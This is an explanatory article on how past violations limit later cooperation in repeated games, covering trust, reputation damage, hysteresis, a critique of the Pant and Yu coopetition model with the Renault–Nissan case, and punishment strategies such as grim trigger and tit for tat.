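# Trust and Reputation in Repeated Games: How Past Violations Limit Later Cooperation

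## Repeated games, trust, reputation and hysteresis

In game theory, a repeated game is a situation in which the same parties face the same choice repeatedly, and each can take into account what the others did before. A supplier and a buyer who trade every month play one, and so do two firms that share research. Repetition gives each side a reason to behave well today, because bad behaviour can lose it the other side's cooperation tomorrow. After a violation, meaning an action that falls short of what the partner had a right to expect, cooperation often stays low long after the violator starts behaving well again. In some relationships it recovers over months or years, and in others it settles at a lower level and stays there. Game theorists, economists and computer scientists have proposed several mechanisms that could make the effects of a violation last, such as punishment, lasting suspicion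 about a partner's character and shared records of misconduct, and these mechanisms differ in whether the harm ever ends.

### The stage games

The stage game is the single interaction that the players repeat. The most studied one is the prisoner's dilemma, which historians usually credit to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who ran an experiment on it in 1950. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell of the table lists player 1's payoff first.

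| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector). Yet two defectors get only 1 each, while two cooperators get 3 each. Any payoffs in this order make a prisoner's dilemma, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) explains, though some authors also require the payoff for mutual cooperation to be at least the average of the best and worst payoffs. Here that average is 2.5, so the condition is met. Without it, two players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other, and steady cooperation would no longer be the natural standard for judging whether a relationship has recovered.

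Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player would gain by changing strategy alone. An equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome for the players.

The prisoner's dilemma treats both sides alike, but in many relationships one side must first decide whether to rely on the other, as in the trust game. EconPort (2006), an online economics teaching site, gives an example in which both players start with $10. The first mover may send money to the second, and whatever she sends is tripled. If she sends everything, the second mover holds $40 and can return any part of it. In a simpler version, she sends all or nothing, and he returns either $20 or nothing. If she sends nothing, each ends with $10. If she sends everything, each ends with $20 if he repays her, but she ends with nothing and he has $40 if he doesn't. A second mover who cares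 only about money keeps it all. A first mover who foresees this sends nothing, so each ends with $10 instead of $20.

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) ran the original trust game experiment in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. Partners were anonymous, and the design ruled out repeat dealings, contracts and threats of punishment. They still found reciprocity, and first movers who counted on it. This suggests that some trust exists before partners have any history together, so even a first breach can destroy trust.

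### Repetition, discounting and equilibrium

If both players know that the prisoner's dilemma will end after ten rounds, the reasoning that leads them to defect in a single game leads them to defect in every round. In round ten there is no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Nothing they do in round nine can change that, so they defect in round nine as well, and so on back to the first round. This reasoning, called backward induction, predicts actual behavior poorly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in long games of fixed length behave much like people in games of unknown length until the last few rounds.

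The argument works only if the players know which round is last. If they don't, their choices depend on how much they value later payoffs. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much one unit of payoff next period is worth now. A unit two periods away is worth δ², and a payoff of c in every period, starting now, is worth c/(1 − δ). John Nash, in his comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment, pointed out that a fixed chance of the game ending after each round has the same effect as discounting. If dealings have a one in ten chance of ending each month, a player who is otherwise perfectly patient should use δ = 0.9. A payoff of 3 per period forever is then worth 30, and 1 per period forever is worth 10. Defecting once on a cooperator gains 2 in that period.

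A strategy in a repeated game specifies what a player will do after every possible history. Permanent defection by both sides is still an equilibrium, since nobody gains by cooperating alone. But steady cooperation is also an equilibrium if the players are patient enough and each would answer a defection with enough defection of their own. Under the grim trigger strategy, for instance, a player who sees a defection never cooperates again. Theorists usually also require subgame perfection, meaning that following the strategy must remain in each player's interest after every history, including those the players never expect to see. This rules out threats that players would not carry out.

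The same payoffs can support a good outcome and a bad one, and a violation can move the players from one to the other without changing the payoffs. Mailath and Samuelson (2013) point out in *Reputations in Repeated Games* that after any history, the remaining game is identical to the original. A supplier who cheated in March can deliver in April at the same cost and for the same price as before. If the buyer orders less in April, the reason must be something the players carried over from March, such as a plan to punish, a belief or a written record.

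### State variables, trust, reputation and the record

Few players could remember the full history of a long game. Each round of the prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, so ten rounds can unfold in 1,048,576 ways and twenty rounds in more than a trillion. Theorists and real traders therefore both simplify the history. A state variable summarizes the part of the past that matters for what happens next. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, builds the idea by sorting histories into a finite number of groups, so that the next outcome depends only on the group. A central bank that set interest rates by current inflation alone would treat any two histories that ended in the same inflation rate as equivalent. A separate rule specifies how the state changes from one period to the next.

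The modeller's choice of state variable determines whether a past breach can have lasting effects. A buyer who remembers only whether the last delivery was good cannot hold a grudge, while one who remembers only whether the supplier has ever cheated cannot forgive. The Ergodic Theorem, which Page calls neglected, gives three conditions under which early events do not affect the long-run distribution of outcomes: there are finitely many states, the rules for moving among them never change, and some sequence of moves leads from any state to any other. Anyone who thinks a breach can do permanent harm must therefore say which condition fails. For the unforgiving buyer it is the third, because no sequence of deliveries leads from "has cheated" back to "has never cheated".

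Treated as a state variable, trust is one player's current confidence that a particular partner will cooperate. Reputation is what others believe about a player because of that player's past conduct, and it can exist without direct dealings. In an example from Mailath and Samuelson, people are wary of a watch that a stranger offers on a subway platform but more comfortable with a special deal from an established jeweller. The record is the evidence behind these beliefs, such as ratings, delivery logs or credit files, and it may be partial, noisy or erased. The three need not change together. If a trading site deletes its old ratings, a cheat gets a clean record and perhaps a clean reputation among newcomers, but the customers who lost money still do not trust the cheat.

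The literature uses "reputation" less consistently. Mailath and Samuelson observe that some theorists use it only to describe an equilibrium in which deviation is punished, which "adds nothing to the formal analysis". Others use it to mean a belief about what kind of player the partner is, and that belief does affect the analysis. In *Trust Dynamics in Strategic Coopetition*, a computational model of organisations that both cooperate and compete, Pant and Yu (2025) use the word for one party's running tally of another's violations. Because only one party holds that tally, "reputation damage" is the safer name for it.

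### Slow recovery, path dependence and hysteresis

Suppose a furniture maker buys timber every month from the same mill. Its trust is the probability it assigns to an order arriving complete and up to standard, and it buys that share of its timber from the mill. For years its trust has been 0.90. Then the mill ships a load of unseasoned wood, and trust drops to 0.30. The mill never ships bad wood again. The table shows how trust changes from that point under three assumptions about the maker.

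| Months after the breach | Quick recovery | Slow recovery | Hysteresis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| 12 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 60 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 120 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Under quick recovery, the maker judges the mill by its latest deliveries, and the gap between present and former trust halves every month. Under slow recovery, the maker keeps the incident on record and reduces its weight by 3 per cent a month. In the hysteresis column, the maker has stopped ordering fine-grade timber from the mill and buys only rough planks. Good planks restore some of its trust, but they don't show whether the fine-grade timber is reliable, so the maker never receives the deliveries that could remove its doubt.

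In a slow recovery, cooperation returns to its earlier level but takes much longer to recover than it took to fall. Hysteresis is the persistence of an effect after its cause has gone, so restoring the old conditions does not restore the old outcome. The two differ in whether cooperation would return to its old level if the violator behaved perfectly for ever. It would for the maker with the file, though ten years are not quite enough, but not for the maker who buys only planks. The test assumes perfect behaviour because a violator who still slips now and then gives fresh cause for distrust, and it sets no time limit because no finite wait can prove that a recovery will never come. Under imperfect monitoring, players see only a noisy sign of what their partner did, so even perfect conduct will sometimes look bad. Cooperation after the breach should then be compared with the level that the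 same noise allowed before it.

The early part of a recovery is a poor guide to its end. For the first thirteen months, the slow-recovery curve lies below the hysteresis curve, so an observer with a year of data would probably misidentify which relationship was permanently damaged. A permanent loss can also be smaller than a temporary one, depending on how heavily the partners discount the future. At δ = 0.9, the discounted total of the timber orders that the mill loses is about 1.1 months' worth of the maker's timber under quick recovery, 4.7 under slow recovery and 4.4 under hysteresis, so the permanent loss is slightly smaller than the loss under slow recovery. At δ = 0.99, the totals are 1.2, 15.1 and 40.4. Whether a loss ends therefore matters much more to patient partners than to impatient ones.

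Path dependence is a different property. In Page's strict sense, a process is path-dependent when the order of past events can affect the outcome, and not only which events occurred. For the quick-recovery maker, a bad load in January followed by eleven good ones leaves trust at 0.90 in December, while the same twelve loads with the bad one last leave it at 0.30. If the mill delivers only good loads from then on, trust ends at 0.90 in both cases, so the order matters along the way but not in the long run. Page lists confusing the two among the common misunderstandings of the subject, because history can shape each period's outcome without changing the long-run equilibrium. A breach can also do permanent harm even though its date makes no lasting difference. Under the plank-buying rule, a breach in the second month and one in the two-hundredth both lead to 0.50 in the end.

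Many authors use "hysteresis" for what is only slow recovery, and some say so openly. Blanchard and Summers (1986), in *Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem*, first define it strictly: unemployment shows hysteresis when it depends on its own past values with coefficients that sum to exactly 1, so a shock never fades. They then say they will use the word "more loosely", for sums close to 1. If the sum is even slightly below 1, however, shocks eventually fade. For British unemployment from 1890 to 1985, they estimated a coefficient of 0.93 a year, which means that half of any shock is gone within ten years and nearly all of it within fifty. But the standard error was 0.04, which puts the estimate less than two standard errors from 1. Almost a century of data could barely distinguish temporary effects from permanent ones, and few trading relationships leave a series that long.

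Göcke (2002), in *Various Concepts of Hysteresis Applied in Economics*, reserves the phrase "genuine" hysteresis for a temporary shock that switches a system from one branch of behaviour to another. The maker's move from full orders to planks is such a switch. Under the strict definition in the unemployment study, every shock leaves a permanent mark, however small, whereas a system with branches can absorb minor breaches of trust and change permanently only when one is large enough to carry it past a tipping point.

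The loose usage can mislead in the trust literature because papers often describe their models in strong language about permanence. Pant and Yu write that damaged relationships "cannot return to their original state", and a follow-up, *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026), repeats that heavy reputation damage prevents trust from rebuilding even with sustained cooperation. But by the test of perfect behaviour for ever, the 2025 model shows slow recovery, because the damage fades by about 3 per cent a period once violations stop, the same rate as in the maker's file, and the limit on trust lifts as the damage fades. Pant and Yu report a median recovery of 111 per cent after 35 periods of cooperation.

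## Trust and accumulated damage as two state variables

A single trust score can be the same for a new partner and a disgraced one. A buyer may put the chance of a good delivery at 0.57 both for a supplier it hardly knows and for one it trusted until a breach last month. If that score is the only state variable, the same later conduct must change both relationships in the same way. Pant and Yu separate the two cases by having each player keep two numbers for each partner, both ranging from 0 to 1. Trust, T, follows recent conduct, while reputation damage, R, rises with every violation and fades slowly. The model comes from requirements engineering, the work of establishing what a software system must do.

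### The equations

In each period a player compares the partner's action with a baseline, the level of cooperation that a contract, a norm or past practice entitles the player to expect. Actions are quantities, such as money invested or information shared. The comparison produces a signal:

s = tanh(κ × (action − baseline))

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, turns a deviation of any size into a number between −1 and 1, and κ sets how steeply. With κ at its usual value of 1, a partner one unit above the baseline produces s = 0.76, and one unit below produces s = −0.76. Three units below produces s = −0.995, so a violation worse than that barely changes s.

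A positive signal raises trust by

λ₊ × s × (1 − T) × (1 − R)

and a negative signal lowers it by

λ₋ × |s| × T × (1 + ξD).

The two rates, λ₊ and λ₋, are typically 0.10 and 0.30. D measures how much the player depends on the partner, and ξ sets how much that dependence magnifies a loss of trust. To find D, Pant and Yu list what the player needs from the partner, weight each need by its importance, multiply each weight by how critical the partner is to meeting that need, and add the results. For the carmaker Nissan's early dependence on Renault, they give finance a weight of 0.50 and a criticality of 0.9, access to European markets 0.30 and 0.7, and technology 0.20 and 0.6. D is then 0.45 + 0.21 + 0.12 = 0.78.

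A violation also raises damage by μ × |s| × (1 − R), with μ typically 0.60. Damage falls by a fraction f of its current level each period. At the typical f of 0.03, it halves in about 23 periods. Pant and Yu suggest 0.05 for organisations with high staff turnover and 0.02 for stable ones that keep good records, which gives half-lives of about 14 and 34 periods.

Trust affects behaviour through one term in the player's payoff:

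ρ × T × (partner's action − baseline) × own action

Suppose ρ is 0.20, its typical value, and the partner is one unit above the baseline. Each unit the player contributes then adds an extra 0.16 to their payoff when trust is 0.80, but only 0.11 when trust is 0.57. Lower trust therefore gives the player less reason to return good treatment. Less intuitively, it also gives them less reason to retaliate. If the partner is one unit below the baseline, each unit the player contributes lowers their payoff by an extra 0.16 or 0.11 at the same two trust levels. If the partner exactly meets the baseline, the term is zero and trust has no effect on the payoff.

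### One violation

Suppose a relationship has T = 0.80, R = 0, D = 0.5 and ξ = 0.5, with the typical values for everything else, and the partner falls one unit short once. Trust drops by 0.30 × 0.76 × 0.80 × 1.25 = 0.23, to 0.57, and damage rises to 0.60 × 0.76 = 0.46.

From then on, the partner's accumulated damage stays one unit above the baseline. The first good period adds 0.018 to trust, compared with 0.033 if damage had stayed at zero. After this single lapse, trust takes 16 good periods to return to 0.80, compared with 10 without the damage.

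Most of the difficulty comes from the unequal rates. Pant and Yu stress that trust falls three times as fast as it rises, which is the ratio of λ₋ to λ₊. The actual steps also depend on the current level of trust, because a highly trusted partner has a lot of trust to lose and little left to gain. At T = 0.80, a good act of the same size as the violation would have raised trust by only 0.015, a fifteenth of what the violation took away.

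### Whether damage caps trust

In Pant and Yu's equation, the factor (1 − R) multiplies each gain in trust, which slows the growth of trust but does not cap it, although they call 1 − R a "trust ceiling" and write that trust cannot exceed it. After the violation above, the gap between trust and 1 shrinks by about 4 per cent in the first good period. As damage fades, this percentage rises towards 7.6 per cent, and trust approaches 1.

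Even damage that never faded would not cap trust. With R fixed at 0.46, the distance would keep shrinking by 4 per cent a period, and trust would regain 0.80 after 19 periods. Recovery would stop only if R equalled 1, which it cannot reach because each violation adds only part of the gap between R and 1.

The follow-up report of April 2026, *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, attributes a different rule to the earlier paper. In this version, trust rises by λ₊ × s × (1 − R − T), or not at all if T is already above 1 − R. Trust therefore cannot rise past the ceiling of 1 − R, and the effects of the same violation last much longer.

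| Good periods since the violation | Damage, R | Trust if R were 0 | Trust, October 2025 rule | Trust, April 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 35 | 0.16 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| 42 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Right after the violation, the ceiling is 0.54, below the remaining level of trust. Trust therefore starts to rise only in the fourth good period. It takes 42 periods to regain 0.80. The ceiling rises as damage fades, so this is still slow recovery. The two rules differ in kind only if damage never fades. Trust would then still return to 1 under the October rule but stay at 0.57 forever under the April rule, which is true hysteresis. Whether the model contains a permanent loss thus depends on f, which Pant and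 Yu always set above zero.

The documentation for their software, *Trust Dynamics*, uses the April rule and claims that even infinite cooperation cannot restore trust. In its example, a violation leaves trust at 0.30 and damage at 0.40, and trust is stuck at 0.60 after 50 good periods. The example keeps the ceiling on trust fixed, but the documentation also says that damage fades by 3 per cent a period, which raises the ceiling. With the partner one unit above the baseline, its code gives trust of about 0.86 after 50 periods. Another page of the documentation, Coopetition-Gym's *RecoveryRace-v0*, correctly describes a ceiling that rises as reputation heals.

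Coopetition-Gym's *trust dilemma* uses a third version, in which trust rises as if there were no damage and the program then caps it at 1 − R. Applied to the violation above, this would lower trust from 0.57 to 0.54 in the first period of good behaviour, and trust would regain 0.80 after about 29 periods. Anyone who uses the model to predict a recovery has to say which rule they mean, because the predictions range from 16 to 42 periods.

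All these figures assume a partner who does better than the baseline. If the partner exactly meets it, s = 0 and trust does not change. If the supplier goes back to delivering only what the contract requires, damage fades to zero but trust stays at 0.57 permanently. Under perfect behaviour for ever, the model therefore shows slow recovery if "perfect" means exceeding expectations, but a permanent loss if it means meeting them. Pant and Yu do not draw this distinction, though it follows from their signal.

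*Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* models reciprocity by comparing a partner's contribution with the partner's own average over the last few periods, so expectations adapt to recent conduct. With a five-period average, a partner who raises its contribution by one unit and keeps it there would be 1 unit above the average at first, then 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and finally 0. If trust were updated from the same signal, reliable conduct would stop earning trust after five periods, however far trust still was from its old level.

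The damage variable has relatively little effect on trust after a single violation, but a large effect when violations recur. Suppose the partner is one unit above the baseline nine times out of ten and one unit below it the tenth time. Without the damage variable, trust would settle into a cycle between 0.56 and 0.78. With it, under the October rule, trust moves between 0.34 and 0.48, because each new violation arrives before the damage from the last has faded.

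### What the simulations can show

Pant and Yu ran the October model under 78,125 parameter settings, using five values for each of seven parameters. They present three of the model's results as robust: trust falls about three times as fast as it rises, dependence speeds up the fall by about 27 per cent, and recovery is slow and constrained.

The first of these is an input, because the reported figure is λ₋ divided by λ₊, and Pant and Yu chose the ranges for both. They varied λ₋ from 0.15 to 0.45 and λ₊ from 0.05 to 0.15, so the ratio had to lie between 1 and 9, and 3 is the ratio of the middle values. Using separate rates is a modelling choice, which they defend by citing psychological research on negativity bias, the tendency to give bad events more weight than good ones. Bayes' rule can produce a similar asymmetry without separate rates if a lapse is stronger evidence about a partner than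 a good act is. The sweep cannot show which explanation is right, and measuring how unequal the rates are in real people requires experiments.

The dependence effect also follows arithmetically from the equation. It is the ratio of the fall in trust at D = 0.8 to the fall at D = 0.2, which the equation fixes at (1 + 0.8ξ)/(1 + 0.2ξ). For ξ = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, this ratio is 1.17, 1.27 and 1.37, matching the minimum, median and maximum that Pant and Yu report.

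In the model, several small violations also do about twice as much harm as one large violation of the same total size, largely because the signal is bounded. In the worked example, a single shortfall of three units lowers trust from 0.80 to 0.50, while three shortfalls of one unit each lower it to 0.29, because tanh increases little after the first unit of a shortfall. If the signal grew in proportion to the shortfall, there would be no such penalty for repetition.

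Recovery is a more informative outcome because it depends on several parameters together. After a severe violation and 35 periods of cooperation, recovery ranged from 79 to 117 per cent, with a median of 111 per cent. More than three quarters of the settings had passed full recovery. Trust took a median of 8 periods, and at most 24, to reach 50 per cent of its original value.

Figures can exceed 100 per cent because trust was still rising when the violation interrupted it, not because the violation helped the relationship. A fairer comparison is with a relationship in which nothing went wrong. In the worked example, 35 good periods bring trust to 0.94, which is 117 per cent of the original 0.80, but unbroken cooperation would have brought it to 0.99. This gap of 0.05 narrows to 0.02 after 50 periods and is almost zero after 100. *Trust Dynamics* makes the same kind of comparison, finds a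 shortfall of about 9 per cent after 35 periods and labels it permanent. Under the October equations, the shortfall closes as recovery continues.

The same paper also lists among its contributions a "maximum 54% recovery after severe violations", which contradicts a sweep whose worst setting reached 79 per cent. The figure equals 1 − 0.60 × 0.76, the supposed ceiling immediately after one violation of one unit. If the figure comes from this calculation, it describes the moment of the breach rather than how far trust can recover. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* repeats it, although in its own illustration a violation lowers trust from 0.80 to 0.56, which is 70 per cent of the old level before any recovery has begun.

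The sweep's sensitivity analysis is also a poor basis for deciding which parameters matter, because at least some entries in its table are wrong. Pant and Yu report that recovery has a correlation of 0.82 with λ₊ and −0.82 with λ₋. When parameters vary independently, as they do in this design, each squared correlation is a share of the variation in recovery, so the squares cannot add up to more than 1. These two add up to 1.34. The table also shows no link between recovery and μ, the severity of the damage, though in the equations a higher μ must slow recovery.

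### Scripted partners and strategic ones

Pant and Yu state three propositions about the model's players, who choose how much to cooperate. The first is that cooperation rises with trust. This follows from the payoff term only when the partner is above the baseline. The second is that the game may have several equilibria, and the initial level of trust determines which one the players reach. Pant and Yu support this with an intuition about feedback between trust and cooperation but do not work out an example. The third is that after severe violations full recovery "may be infeasible within reasonable timeframes". This wording allows for slow recovery, but the argument for the proposition relies on the ceiling that the October equation lacks.

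The sweep does not test any of these propositions, because the simulated partners appear to follow a script. The scenario prescribes a severe violation and then 35 periods of cooperation, whatever the partner would gain or lose by cooperating. Changes in ρ, which affects only payoffs, did not affect any reported outcome. A partner who weighed costs and benefits would have responded to them. Changes in κ also had no effect, although κ determines the size of every signal. The simulation therefore probably fed signals straight into the trust equation, or used deviations so large that tanh was always close to 1 or −1.

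A violation may do lasting harm in a real relationship even if trust recovers when the violator's later good behaviour is scripted. The injured party may cooperate less, the violator may then find good behaviour less worthwhile, and trust may never be repaired.

Later work replaced the scripts with agents that choose their own actions. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, turned the equations into 20 simulated environments and trained 16 learning algorithms in each. In RecoveryRace, for example, two agents start after a major breach, with low trust and high damage, and must repair the relationship themselves. Because they choose their actions, they can in principle fail to repair it even when the equations allow recovery.

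A benchmark reported in *Trust Dynamics* compares a fixed policy that always contributes the same amount with one that contributes at random. The fixed policy ended with trust at 98.7 per cent, against 7.1 per cent for the random one, and earned almost three times as much. Under the model's equations, if a partner is one unit above the baseline half the time and one unit below it the other half, the unequal rates and accumulating damage push trust down to roughly 0.03, even though the partner meets the baseline on average. The documentation concludes that consistency matters more than the level of cooperation, but the comparison does not isolate consistency, because the fixed policy also contributed more on average (55.0 against 47.7 per cent). The level also matters, since a partner who was consistently just below the baseline would lose all trust.

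### The Renault–Nissan case

Pant and Yu also applied the model to the alliance between Renault and Nissan, which began in 1999 when Renault bought 36.8 per cent of a nearly bankrupt Nissan. Carlos Ghosn, whom Renault sent to lead the turnaround, was arrested in Tokyo in November 2018 on charges of financial misconduct. Many observers believed that Nissan executives had engineered the arrest to prevent closer integration. Pant and Yu divided the alliance's history into five phases and assigned each a level of cooperation relative to the baseline.

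| Phase | Periods | Assigned cooperation | Simulated trust at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formation, 1999–2002 | 12 | +1.5 | 0.90 |
| Mature cooperation, 2002–2018 | 40 | +2.0 | 0.95–1.00 |
| Crisis, 2018–2019 | 4 | −3.0 | 0.15 |
| Recovery efforts, 2019–2023 | 15 | +1.2 | 0.25 |
| Since 2023 | 8 | +1.5 | 0.45 |

The case shows why a second state variable is useful. Trust rose from 0.50 to 0.90 in the first 12 periods, but after the crisis it took 23 periods of broadly similar conduct to rise from 0.15 to 0.45. Without damage, the same conduct would have brought it back to about 0.9. A lower λ₊ could reproduce the slow recovery, but trust would then rise too slowly in the early years. With R in the model, the same good behaviour can raise trust less after a breach than it did before.

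It is harder to say whether the real alliance worked like this, because nobody measured trust between the companies. Pant and Yu instead compared the simulation with written accounts of the relationship. They set the parameters from their own reading of the case, designed the marking scheme, and gave the simulation 49 points out of 60. At least 25 of those points follow from the model's design and the inputs they chose. Fifteen are for trust moving in the right direction in each phase, but the equation always moves trust in the direction of the signal, and the signal comes from the cooperation levels they assigned. Five are for trust falling at least 1.5 times as fast as it rises, but they had set the ratio of the rates at 3. Another five are for damage above 0.3, which a four-period violation of three units produces automatically.

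The score is also insensitive to the details of the set-up. *Trust Dynamics* reports the same 49 out of 60 for the same alliance, but it uses yearly instead of quarterly periods, different phases, different rates, a starting trust of 0.30 instead of 0.50, and a marking scheme that gives 12 points to each phase. Because such different set-ups get the same total, the total is little help in deciding whether either is right.

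Pant and Yu read the gap between 0.45 and the earlier level as evidence that trust cannot fully recover. But their simulation ends only 23 periods after the crisis. If the partners kept cooperating at the level of the last phase, the October equations would return trust to 0.95 after roughly another ten years. The alliance is also not a clean test for hysteresis, because the old conditions never came back. Both companies appointed new chief executives, and in 2023 they agreed to cut Renault's stake in Nissan from 43 to 15 per cent. These changes might have kept cooperation below its old level even if nobody remembered the arrest. Pant and Yu acknowledge that they studied one case, had no measurements of trust and explained events that had already happened.

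### A model with one state variable

Eshaghi Gordji and Berahman (2025), in *The Trust-Building Game*, use trust alone. In each period a trust-builder, such as a new brand, either sends a costly signal of reliability (s = 1) or does not (s = 0). The other player's trust then becomes

new T = m × T + (1 − m) × s

where m, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the past. The other player relies on the builder whenever T is at or above a threshold. Both players see everything, and the builder has no hidden character to discover. Eshaghi Gordji and Berahman emphasise this difference from theories that treat reputation as a belief.

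Although the same m governs gains and losses, a trusted builder loses more trust from one missed signal than it gains from one good signal. With m = 0.9 and trust at 0.80, a miss lowers trust by 0.08 and a good signal raises it by 0.02. Some apparent negativity bias can therefore come from the starting level alone. After a miss takes trust to 0.72, four good signals bring it back above 0.80. A missed signal loses a tenth of its remaining weight every period, so a single lapse cannot lower trust permanently under this rule. The timber buyer whose gap in trust halved every month followed a rule of this kind, with m = 0.5.

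Because of the threshold, cooperation changes more abruptly than trust. If the other player requires T to be at least 0.75, the fall from 0.80 to 0.72 ends reliance, and two good signals restore it. In simulations with a threshold of 0.5, Eshaghi Gordji and Berahman found that reliance began around round 3 for m = 0.3, round 5 for m = 0.6 and round 10 for m = 0.9. Starting from zero trust, an unbroken run of good signals would reach that threshold in one, two and seven rounds respectively, so the simulated builder presumably missed some. With a long memory, a single lapse does less harm to an established partner's reputation, but a lost reputation takes longer to rebuild.

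The analysis of strategic behaviour is less convincing. Under the stated payoffs, the relying player gains when the builder signals and loses nothing when it does not, unlike the first mover in the trust game described earlier, who lost $10 when trust was misplaced. Always relying would therefore do at least as well as any threshold, so the threshold is an assumption about behaviour. Eshaghi Gordji and Berahman also conclude that the builder should stop signalling once trust is high enough. But their builder benefits only in periods when it signals and the other player relies on it. Above the threshold, signalling earns an immediate profit and keeps trust high, so stopping can only reduce the builder's payoff.

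Below the threshold, the builder must decide whether to repair trust, and here the model does allow a lasting loss. Suppose signalling reduces the builder's payoff by 1 per period, the other player's reliance adds 2, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. If the builder needs n signals to reach the threshold, repair is worthwhile only when 2 × δⁿ is greater than 1, which means six signals at most. With m = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.75, six signals are enough from any trust level above about 0.53. A builder who starts at 0.80 and misses three signals in a row falls to 0.58 and still has reason to repair trust. After a fourth miss, trust is at 0.52 and a self-interested builder stops signalling. Trust then falls toward zero, even though the updating rule would have allowed a full recovery.

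## Punishment strategies as a memory of violations

A breach can reduce later cooperation even if neither player keeps a trust score or thinks worse of the other. Their strategies only need to prescribe different actions after a breach than before it, because such a strategy has its own state variable.

### Strategies as machines

*Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) treated a strategy as a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states. Each state prescribes an action, and what happens in one period determines the state in the next. The table describes three strategies for the prisoner's dilemma this way, all of which begin with cooperation.

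| Strategy | What the state records | When the player defects | What restores cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | Whether anyone has ever defected | In every period after the first defection | Nothing |
| Tit for tat | The partner's last action | In the period after the partner defects | One cooperative act by the partner |
| k-period punishment | How many periods of punishment remain | For k periods after a defection | The end of the countdown |

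Of the three strategies, only grim trigger produces hysteresis by the test of perfect behaviour for ever. Rasmussen (2006), in *Reputation and Repeated Games*, points out that grim trigger also applies to a player's own defections, so someone who cheats once goes on defecting. This makes sense for the cheat, because against a partner who will defect for ever, defecting earns 1 a period and cooperating earns 0.

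Under tit for tat, recovery depends on what the violator does next. If the violator accepts one retaliation and keeps cooperating, mutual cooperation returns in the following period. If the violator also plays tit for tat, each retaliation provokes another and the players take turns defecting for ever, even though each player's strategy can return to cooperation against a more forgiving opponent. Each player's average payoff is then about 2.5 per period instead of 3.

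Remembering violations may be a burden. In Rubinstein's model, players choose machines to play the game for them. They want the highest average payoff but, among machines that earn the same payoff, prefer the one with the fewest states. While both players cooperate, a state reserved for punishment is never used, so a player can simplify the machine by dropping it, and then nothing deters the partner from defecting. Rubinstein found that steady cooperation cannot be a solution for such players.

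### How long a punishment has to last

A punishment deters a breach if its discounted cost is at least as large as the gain. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting on a cooperator gains 2, and each later period of mutual defection costs 2. A punishment of k periods therefore works if

2 × (δ + δ² + … + δᵏ) ≥ 2.

For grim trigger, the sum has infinitely many terms and equals δ/(1 − δ), which reaches 1 at δ = 0.5. For a two-period punishment, δ + δ² reaches 1 at δ = 0.618. A one-period punishment would need δ = 1, so it never deters a player who discounts the future at all. A third period lowers the requirement to 0.544, close to the 0.5 needed under grim trigger.

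The punishment must also be subgame perfect. Permanent or temporary mutual defection meets this condition, but tit for tat usually does not. A player who defects once against tit for tat and then cooperates gets 5 and 0 over two periods instead of 3 and 3, so the strategy deters defection only if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3. After a defection, a victim who retaliates gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on if both players follow tit for tat, while one who overlooks the breach gets 3 every period. Retaliation is worthwhile only if 5 ≥ 3 + 3δ, or δ ≤ 2/3. Unless δ is exactly 2/3, players patient enough to be deterred by the threat would therefore do better not to carry it out. Rasmussen likewise finds that tit for tat is almost never subgame perfect among players who do not discount.

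### False alarms

Under perfect monitoring, a punishment that deters defection is never used, so its length does not affect the players' payoffs. This changes under imperfect monitoring. Suppose each cooperative period has a 0.05 probability of a false alarm, and a real defection always raises the alarm. Both players see the alarm but cannot tell whether it is false.

Under grim trigger, cooperation then eventually ends for good. It lasts 20 periods on average, but more than half of all relationships have broken down after 14 periods, and fewer than 1 in 100 survive 100 periods. With a two-period punishment, cooperative spells averaging 20 periods alternate with punishments of 2, so the players cooperate 20/22, or 91 per cent, of the time.

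False alarms also weaken deterrence, because good behaviour no longer guarantees good treatment. To deter violations, the sum δ + δ² + … + δᵏ must now reach 1/0.9 instead of 1. The last column of the table shows the discounted value of the relationship at δ = 0.9. Without false alarms, this value would be 30.

| Length of punishment | Lowest δ, no false alarms | Lowest δ, with false alarms | Long-run share of cooperative periods | Value at δ = 0.9 |
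|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 periods | 0.618 | 0.667 | 91% | 28.4 |
| 3 periods | 0.544 | 0.580 | 87% | 27.8 |
| 5 periods | 0.509 | 0.538 | 80% | 26.9 |
| For ever | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0% | 23.8 |

Patient players do best with the shortest punishment that still deters violations. Less patient players need a longer punishment, and for discount factors between 0.526 and 0.538, even five periods are too few.

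Tit for tat does badly here if only one player sees each false alarm. One misreading starts the alternating defections. If the player who is defecting then misreads the other's cooperation as defection, both defect in the next round, and tit for tat keeps them defecting from then on. Laboratory experiments can test how forgiving people are in noisy games like this.

### Price wars without cheating

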